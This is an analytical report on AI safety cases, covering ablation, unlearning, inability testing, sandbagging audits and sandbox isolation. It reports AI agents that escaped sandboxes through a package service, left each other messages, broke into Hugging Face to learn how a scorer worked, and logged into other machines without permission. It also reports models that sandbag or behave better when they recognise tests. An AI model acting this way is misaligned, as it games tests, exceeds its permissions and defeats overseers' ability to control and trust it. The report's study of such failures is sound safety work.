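In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied shared neurons in two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the weights. They trained each network to recognise when certain groups of inputs were switched on together, such as four particular inputs out of 16. A single neuron could help recognise more than one group. They then used gradient ascent until the network never recognised one chosen group but could still recognise the others.

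The network behaved as if it had lost the capability, but its weights for the chosen group had almost the same pattern as before, differing by at most 0.002 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. When Kodama and colleagues retrained such networks only on the other groups, 46% learned to recognise the chosen group again within 60 passes through the data. The retraining mostly moved the weights back along the path that gradient ascent had taken. They also trained new networks to imitate the originals on the permitted groups alone. The new weights did not resemble the old pattern, and retraining on other groups never restored the capability.

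Whether a behaviour depends on one part or several can also vary with how researchers divide up the model. In Erramilli's compiled model, one internal value records that A came directly before B, and the behaviour depends on that value alone if researchers count it as a part. If they look only at the earlier values, which record the previous letter and the current letter, neither is enough by itself. Adding up the separate effects of these earlier values explained only about half of the variation in the detector, while including their combination explained all of it.

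Researchers have to guess which units of an ordinary language model are useful, because no compiler has labelled them as it would in a compiled model. An ablation study can only test the units they chose.

### Several circuits that work equally well

A model may not use a particular circuit even if that circuit can produce the model's behaviour on its own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

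In one network, researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time when run as separate networks. For each circuit, they listed the simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, that its neurons might be carrying out. Each circuit had about 536 possible interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

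Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

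Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks compared with language models. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would. They also point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

An argument that a capability has been removed can still hold despite this ambiguity, because the developer only has to show that every working circuit has lost something it needs. If all 85 circuits share a neuron, disabling that neuron is enough, whichever circuit the network uses. Finding and disabling one circuit proves much less. An argument that depends on *how* the model reaches its answer, for example that it refuses because it has recognised a harmful request, is harder to defend if a different explanation fits the same evidence.

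### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers often use a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, and engineers might hope that the result would tell them where to edit that fact. Researchers scramble the input so that the model can no longer give the fact, then restore the internal values of one layer at a time until the answer returns. This is a sufficiency test because it checks whether a layer's values are enough to bring back the answer.

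*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with attempts to replace stored facts. Researchers could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones tracing had identified, and the tracing results did not indicate which layer would be best to edit. Restoring a layer shows that it carries the information under those conditions, but an edit can succeed by changing the answer at any point before the output. A developer who has located a dangerous fact therefore still has to test whether an edit at that location works.

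### A microprocessor with a "Donkey Kong transistor"

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed that these difficulties also arise in a device that people designed and fully understand, so they don't come only from our ignorance of neural networks. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console, accurate down to the individual transistor. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors and could start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and recorded whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture.

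| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

The transistors form circuits for simple operations such as addition, so none is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. A researcher could wrongly conclude otherwise because, by the usual test, each of the 186 transistors is necessary for one game and not for the others. This result arises because one game needed an operation before its first picture that the others did not. The 1,565 transistors with no effect may also have been in use, since a game might have failed after its first picture.

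Here too, disabling a part meant giving it a particular value. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on, and forcing it off might have produced a different table. They suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition, instead of starting a whole game. Researchers likewise learn more about a language model from a narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, than from a broad one, such as "helping with biology".

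Brown (2014) makes a similar point with a parable in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and picks out the few with faulty displays. All of these have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still does not know how the computer works.

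For a safety case, it may be enough to know that a part is necessary, without understanding how the whole machine works. For example, someone who knows nothing about graphics can stop a computer from displaying a picture by removing its only video card. But the argument depends on no other part being able to drive a display, and tests on damaged computers of one design cannot show that.

Biologists commonly call a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour if silencing the neurons stops the behaviour and stimulating them starts it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) criticise this usage in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*. In logic, the phrase means that each of two things guarantees the other. The experiments show something weaker, because stimulating the neurons produces the behaviour only if the animal's muscles and other nerves also work.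 Yoshihara and Yoshihara propose "indispensable and inducing" instead, but would prefer researchers to spell out what their experiments suggest. A safety case should do this too, as in "With these attention heads replaced by their average output, the model answered none of our 500 test questions."

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Developers use a kind of ablation in safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes good results hard to trust. Researchers can look for internal patterns that appear when a scenario resembles a test, suppress them, and run the scenario again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in the model's 2025 system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model misbehave more often in some tests.

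A result like this is evidence that the model's good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test. It is not conclusive, because altering a model's internal numerical values can also make it behave erratically for unrelated reasons. Researchers can check for this by suppressing other patterns just as strongly. If the model misbehaves as much as it did in the original experiment, the original result is only weak evidence about test recognition.

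If the behaviour does not get worse, there are several possible explanations. The model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test. It may recognise tests through patterns the researchers did not find, or other parts may have made up for the ones they suppressed, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. The suppression may have been too weak. Or the scenarios may have been unable to elicit misbehaviour, in which case suppressing the model's recognition of tests would not have changed the outcome.

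A null result is more informative if the researchers can show that the method would have detected an effect. They could train a copy of the model to misbehave only when it does not recognise a test, then check that suppressing the signs of test recognition brings out the bad behaviour in that copy. Success would show that the method can work, although a behaviour deliberately trained into a model may be easier to bring out than one that emerged on its own. Even then, the null result can support only the claim that these particular signs of test recognition made no measurable difference at the strengths and in the scenarios tested. The model might still behave differently in tests in other ways.

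### Predicting combinations nobody has tried

Much of the work before 2025 tried to find a circuit and then argue for it. Erramilli suggests treating an account of a model's parts as a set of predictions. Researchers disable some combinations of parts, use the results to predict the effects of disabling combinations they held back, and then check those predictions. If the predictions fail, the account is missing something, such as a backup part that takes over when another is disabled.

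Erramilli's study covers 13 heads, of which three are main, eight backup and two negative. They can be switched on or off in 8,192 combinations, and the study measured 240 of them. Predictions that added up the effects of each group explained 75% of the variation in the combinations held back. Letting each group's effect depend on the other groups raised this to 91%. A similar experiment tested the refusal of requests in Qwen 2.5, a more recent model with 7 billion weights. There, adding up separate effects explained 98% of the variation after a small correction for scale, without letting the effects depend on one another. Parts therefore do not always compensate for one another, and researchers can find out whether they do without testing every combination.

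A high score can hide failures in the cases that matter for safety. In the compiled model that looks for A followed by B, Erramilli reconstructed one version of the detector by adding up the separate effects of the earlier values. The reconstruction scored 93%, mainly because the pattern is usually absent and it got those cases right, but it missed the rare cases in which the pattern was present. A developer who wants to rule out a rare dangerous behaviour needs to search for the combinations and inputs that produce it instead of relying on an average. Wang and colleagues did this kind of search when they looked for the most damaging choice of heads.

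Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the whole field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They propose common standards for judging claims about a model's mechanisms, and count false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that deceives its developers. On this evidence, an ablation study can support a safety case or reveal a weakness in it, but is not yet enough to establish the case by itself.

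### Training a capability into a part that can be removed

Developers could avoid some of these problems by deciding before training which weights will hold a capability. In ordinary training, every document can adjust every weight. With *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer labels the documents on a dangerous subject and lets them adjust only a chosen group of weights. The other documents train the rest of the model. Before release, the developer deletes the chosen group, whose function is known from how it was trained.

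Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model on English Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to dedicated weights and then deleted those weights. When some of the labels were wrong, the method gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. With filtering, a mislabelled document that gets through trains the whole model. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal values.

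These experiments are still much smaller than the training of a leading commercial model. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model had 254 million weights. The largest models that Maiwald and colleagues mention in this line of work had 5 billion, in a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues. The developer also has to show that the deletion worked. Parts of the model that the developer didn't assign to biology may also have learned some, so the reduced model needs the same relearning tests as a filtered one.

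Maiwald and colleagues point out that the method has one practical advantage over filtering, which is that a single training run can produce both a complete model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and a reduced one for everyone else. But the company then has to protect the complete model. Anyone who steals its weights has the dangerous capability at once, whereas someone who steals a filtered model still has to find the missing data and train the model on it.

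## Arguing from tests that a model cannot do something

Most developers who claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability test the finished model rather than removing anything from it. They give it dangerous tasks, or harmless tasks that require the same skills, and argue from its failures that it could not cause the harm. This is the usual form of the inability argument. It does not require knowing what any group of weights does, so it avoids the difficulties of ablation. But a model can fail a test for many reasons other than inability.

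### From a list of attacks to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for hacking. Its top claim is that a model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks, and the developer supports it in four steps:

1. List the ways in which someone could use the model to do harm. Each entry, called a *risk model*, names an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid.
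2. Choose *proxy tasks*, which testers can run safely, for each entry. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them.
3. Try hard to get the model's best performance, and show that it still does not raise the non-expert to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
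4. Watch for new kinds of attack, and commit to revising the safety case or taking the model offline.

The table matches these steps to the three premises from the fault tree. The developer has taken no measure against the capability, so the effectiveness premise becomes the claim that the model really lacks it.

| Step | What has to be true | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| List of attacks | Every unacceptable attack is on the list, or is harder than one that is | Necessity |
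| Proxy tasks | The attack requires the skills that the tasks test | Necessity |
| Test results | The model lacks those skills and did not merely fail to show them | Effectiveness |
| Monitoring and revision | Changes in the model or its surroundings do not make the other claims false | Persistence |

Goemans and colleagues test only the easiest attacks, to limit how many they have to cover. They argue that if the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is more reliable for people than for models, which sometimes fail at things people find easy but do well at things people find hard.

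The template also divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. This covers every attack, but nobody can list the novel ones. The template deals with those by monitoring, which replaces a necessity claim with a promise to react in time. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm may come before the developer reacts, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model at all.

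Goemans and colleagues state the top claim without a number because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical limit on risk, such as the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues used as an example.

### What failing or passing a proxy task shows

A model that fails a test of one way to cause harm may still be able to cause that harm in another way. For example, a model that cannot find new flaws in a company's software might still break in by using a published flaw that the company has not fixed, or by tricking an employee into revealing a password. Its failure to find new flaws is therefore evidence only that it cannot carry out attacks that require one.

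If an attack requires a particular skill, the developer only has to show that the model fails at that skill. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of proxy tasks, one for finding a flaw and one for exploiting it. They call the tasks adequate if poor performance on either set would make the risk model of no concern, since the attacker has to do both. In terms of cut sets, the developer has to show that each route is missing one condition. But the user may supply that condition instead of the model. A criminal who is already good at finding flaws needs help only with exploiting them, so the list needs a separate entry for this attacker, with its own tests.

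The template also accepts tasks that predict success at real attacks but aren't a necessary step in them. These tasks are weaker evidence because a model could fail them and still succeed at an attack. Similarly, good spelling may predict who writes good essays, but a poor speller can write one with a spell-checker.

Passing a proxy task does not show that the harm is possible. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge has a known solution, and usually nobody is defending the system. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, on CTFs and on five "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where the model has to chain several steps together. They were looking for signs of "High" capability, which OpenAI defines as a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm.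 They thought that doing well on these tests would not guarantee that a model had reached High, but that doing badly would strongly suggest it lacked skills needed to carry out cyberattacks by itself.

The model did well on capture-the-flag challenges written for high school students but completed none of the five cyber ranges without hints. Four of the ranges were easy, and the researchers expected a security professional to solve all of them, although they had not tested any professionals. Failing an easy version of a necessary task is good evidence that a model cannot do the real task, which is harder.

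Developers also need to know how people score on a test to tell which model score would be dangerous. One of OpenAI's tests asks for the errors in laboratory protocols, and an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54%. Experiments can measure how much a model helps a novice, but volunteers may try less hard than a determined attacker, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on, which is a reason to have outsiders check the choice.

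### The statistics of zero successes

Suppose the model fails every trial. If its true chance of success per trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, it will fail *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit, the developer needs enough trials that a model exactly at the limit would fail all of them no more than 5% of the time:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − limit)

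*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this formula to decide when a run of failures is long enough to stop testing. An upper limit of 1 in 100 on the success rate requires 299 trials, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. The rule of three gives almost the same answer by setting the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success. The limit never reaches zero, as Hanley and Lippman-Hand pointed out about medical risks in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes their work as seminal.

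A test of a few hundred prompts that finds no harmful answers is informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much such a result should change an evaluator's mind for 520 prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench. If the evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 or to 1 in 200, then by Kaur's formula, 520 harmless answers reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result reduces it only to about 44%.

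A test provides stronger evidence if it would almost certainly get a harmful answer from a dangerous model. Kaur imagines skilled testers who would get a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by these testers cuts the odds that the model is dangerous rather than acceptable by a factor of nine. In the 1-in-1,000 case, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide the same evidence. Tests like this suit inability arguments, because a model that really has a skill should show it fairly often when a competent person asks in the right way. The 90% is only an illustration. To estimate the rate for a real test, developers have to try their methods on a model they know has the skill.

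### Why 3,000 attempts may not be 3,000 trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer gives a model 30 challenges and runs each one 100 times. If the model fails a given challenge for the same reason every time, such as being unable to operate a tool, the 3,000 attempts amount to only about 30 independent trials. These rule out success rates above roughly 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support.

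Test writers also prefer tasks that are safe, quick to mark and already solved, while attackers try whatever might work and change their approach when it fails. A large set of tasks can therefore miss the inputs an attacker would find. Kaur points out that if a model recognises tests and adopts a single policy of holding back, all the results depend on that policy, so more tests of the same kind add little information.

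Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level CTFs. Someone searching open-source code for flaws in private can make this many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system probably can't, because the failures would attract attention. A claim that a model cannot do something should therefore state how many attempts it covers.

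### Trying hard enough

A developer who asks a model once, without giving it any tools, learns little if it fails. Goemans and colleagues treat weak elicitation and sandbagging as the two main defeaters of the test results. The effort needed for elicitation depends on the attacker. A few sensible prompts may be enough if the attacker is a novice, but a safety case about skilled attackers has to cover better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that helps the model plan, and fine-tuning. Testers should continue until further work does little to improve the model's performance.

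Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model as an attacker might, assuming technical expertise and a computing budget that could run to millions of dollars. They first trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning with a web browser and specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

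The biology scores rose substantially, but the model remained below the human expert baseline at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3, another OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. The training for hacking made little difference. Scores on professional CTFs stayed within the margin of error, the model still solved none of the cyber ranges without hints, and no other elicitation method added more than four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

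This is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone, but it has gaps. The conclusion relies partly on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, so a mistake about o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. Most of the hacking failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. Better supporting software might fix some of these problems, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was basic. They also did not train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

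OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk because other open models were already about as capable. This differs from arguing that the model is unable to do something dangerous, since a dangerous model can still add little to the capabilities already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a high level of risk without any single release looking important.

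A safety margin is one response to the worry about weak elicitation. Suppose experts think a score of 60% would make a model dangerous, and that better prompts and tools have typically added up to 15 points to the scores of similar models after release. A score of 30% leaves enough margin, but a score of 50% does not, even though both are below 60%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* makes the more general point that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because small errors in the test or the threshold could then change the conclusion.

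### Unable or unwilling

One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not show that it lacked the knowledge. After the fine-tuning, which included training against refusals, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On the hacking tests, the released model never refused, so refusal does not explain its failures there.

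In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blur the distinction between a model that cannot do something and one that refuses to. They reviewed 112 publications and classified the claims, arguments and evidence that safety cases use. They call a claim that relies on limits to what a system can do "control-based" if something outside the model imposes the limit, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and "intrinsic" if the limit is inside the model. Intrinsic limits include both a lack of knowledge and refusals learned in training. Their example of an intrinsic argument is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and they cite refusal training as support.

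OpenAI's experiment directly tested that argument and contradicted it. Wallace and colleagues slightly adjusted the training settings and brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% without reducing the model's scores on general science questions. If someone who has the weights can train a limit away so easily, the limit is on the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Refusal training is also a safeguard, and Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding even without any safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, refusal training fits better under trustworthiness, or under control if the developer also prevents users from retraining the model.

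Lee and colleagues say that their categories may overlap, but it is still useful to know whether an inspector should examine the model or the software around it. A safety case also has to address what would bring the dangerous behaviour back. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to be given new information, but if the model has the knowledge and refuses to use it, a jailbreak or a short period of fine-tuning may be enough.

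### Looking for hidden ability

A refusal is visible in the transcript, but a model that sandbags gives wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues) cited experiments in which leading models behaved differently during tests and imitated less capable systems.

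Taylor and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three models were honest but could have odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activations.

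The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The probes did better than reading transcripts, but the odd habits set off false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its survey that probes also generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

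Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After fine-tuning on one correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full level. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the developer needs the model's best score and doesn't have to explain why an earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging.

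Training worked only when the correct answer came from the test on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tests, or against open refusals, did not work. A developer therefore needs at least one good answer to train on, and for some dangerous tasks nobody may have one. Taylor and colleagues also caution that training may recover abilities more easily from models with a password than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and their tests had clear right answers, unlike many real tasks.

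Underperformance can also arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues count shallow unlearning, the kind that relearning tests expose, as a possible source of sandbagging.

### Skills that scheming would require

Testing directly whether a model can scheme is difficult, because a scheming model would try to hide it. A developer can instead test for simpler skills that scheming requires. If the model lacks one of them, it cannot carry out the scheme. Google DeepMind used this approach in the safety case that RobotCorp's analysts started from, where the required skills were basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of a human expert.

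Barrett, Bloomfield and others reviewed that case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They first looked for examples of severe harm that required no stealth. One was the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike distributed in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also cite Knight Capital, although its loss was well below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

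Both cases show that one change can do enormous damage once it gets past ordinary checks, though both were accidents and so do not show that a schemer could have done the same thing deliberately. A model with the right access might have to deceive its overseers only once, which takes less stealth than hiding a long campaign. The examples therefore weaken the claim that scheming requires the stealth of a top human, but it may still require some.

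DeepMind cited two works as evidence of an expert consensus on situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that these works support the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but do not establish that a model below some basic level is unable to cause severe harm. The reviewers also found that DeepMind's test results give moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the two abilities in actual use.

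A low score on a test of situational awareness is also unusually ambiguous, because a model has to realise that it is being tested before it can deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". The score could mean that the model has little situational awareness, or that it has enough to hide its ability. The reviewers object that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on the test before recording the score, as Taylor and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

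The persistence premise is also weak, because developers want their models to have these abilities. An assistant is more useful when it can identify which system it is working in and what its tools can do. The reviewers therefore ask that the argument state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

They could not tell whether DeepMind had used this safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. The argument is harder to make for newer models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes experiments that suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so a developer could hardly claim that this model was unaware of its situation.

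### When a developer cannot show inability

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. The developer has the burden of proof in a safety case, so the cautious course is to treat the model as if it had the capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

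OpenAI faced a similar decision over hacking with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the level above High. In September it concluded that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, it would have treated a Critical model as less dangerous in the meantime.

Developers can still argue that a model is unable to do something after it has passed one threshold, if there is a higher threshold it has not reached. Anthropic claims, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The four steps of the cyber template also apply to this claim, but two are harder. Testers have to choose tasks that a novel weapon would require without knowing what the weapon would be, and they may have no correct answers to fine-tune the model on.

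Developers who rely on safeguards still need to show that the model cannot do certain things. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a safety case based on safeguards against human misuse. The developer would still have to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm intentionally, because safeguards designed to stop a human user may not stop the model itself.

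## Restricting what a capable model can reach

A developer who cannot show that a model lacks hacking skills can still limit what it can hack. Developers usually do this by running the model's commands in a *sandbox*, a real or virtual computer with few connections to anything else. Nuclear weapon designers also rely on barriers, but a model, unlike a fire, might try one barrier after another until it finds a gap.

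### The two claims of an isolation argument

Clymer and colleagues divide an isolation argument into two claims:

- **Channels:** the AI system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels.
- **Inability:** the system cannot cause the unacceptable outcome by acting through those channels.

Their example is an "air-gapped" system that can interact only with a few trusted developers, and only by writing to them. The inability claim is then that nothing it writes could lead to a catastrophe, even if a developer runs its code without reading it or it persuades someone to plug in a network cable.

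The channel claim is a necessity premise, so it requires a complete list of channels, including indirect ones. Suppose a sandbox can contact only a file store, and the file store can contact the internet. If the model can make the file store send a request on its behalf, the model can reach the internet, but a list of the sandbox's own connections would omit that channel.

To find such routes, an engineer can start with the sandbox, add everything it can contact, then everything those systems can contact, and so on until nothing new appears. In a large data centre this list would soon include almost everything, so the engineer has to cross out links that the model could not use, for example because the file store sends only the requests its designers intended. But crossing out a link this way assumes a limit on the model's skill, because a good enough hacker might find a flaw in the file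 store.

Both claims therefore become harder to defend as models improve. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, even if the sandbox is unchanged. Clymer and colleagues structure control arguments like inability arguments, but with restrictions in place, so the developer has to show that neither users nor AI systems can get around them. To be cautious, the developer assumes that some copies of the model will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe.

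### Barriers and instructions

A firewall, an account without permission to open a file, and a physically separate machine all restrict a model from outside. They work the same way whether or not the model cooperates. An instruction to stay within the task and a refusal learned in training both depend on the model's cooperation.

OpenAI describes an incident that involved both kinds of restriction. A model in internal use at the company noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines, but failed. Only the model's own judgement restricted its access to its user's other machines, and that did not stop it. Its failed attempts to log in to the other employees' machines suggest that permissions blocked it there. OpenAI rated the incident as low in severity.

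To support an external restriction, a developer needs to know how the machines are configured now, and to have someone at least as skilled as the model attack them. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's motives. To rely on an instruction, the developer needs the kind of evidence that Clymer and colleagues require for trustworthiness: reliable tests of the model's behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances, and reasons to expect the same behaviour in use. They warn that real use may differ from the tests (*distribution shift*), and that some inputs may be too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur among millions of uses (*black swans*). A developer who lists "we told the model not to use the internet" as an isolation measure is making a trustworthiness claim, and should support it as one.

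### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release.

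Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

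The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the hidden strings anyway, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the strings. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. An isolation argument therefore has to hold even for a model that is only trying to do well on a test.

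OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the design in enough detail to reconstruct the argument for the sandbox. Agents sometimes need to install software packages. OpenAI did not want them to contact public sources, so it ran its own package service, which could fetch packages from the internet for them.

| Assumption | Did it hold? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes have no direct connection to the internet | Yes | The agents went through the package service instead |
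| The package service gives agents software and nothing else | No | Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet |
| Agents on different tasks cannot communicate | No | Agents left messages for one another in the package service |

The engineers knew about the package service but had treated it only as a source of software, not as a route to the internet or a place to leave messages. Reaching the internet required flaws that nobody had known about, but agents could leave messages with the permissions they needed to install packages, because the service was not designed to keep its users apart. The engineers might have found the messaging problem before the agents did if they had asked what else the service could be used for.

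OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several weaknesses. The technical report warns that someone who assesses each weakness separately may miss such combinations. Like Knight Capital's review of its controls, the tests had not shown that the engineers knew of every route.

### Closing one route and leaving the next

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it.

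The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

The May observations were a rebutting defeater for the channel claim. Blocking the routes the agents had used dealt with that counterexample, but gave no evidence that the service had no other flaws. OpenAI needed either a new argument for keeping the service or a sandbox without it. After the breach, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment.

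### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI already monitored models' chains of thought in many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It later estimated that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The company had also switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking, with good reason, because a test of hacking skill is useless if a filter blocks the hacking. But that reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads what the agents write, since reading does not change their scores. Without the filters or the monitor, the evaluation's safety depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

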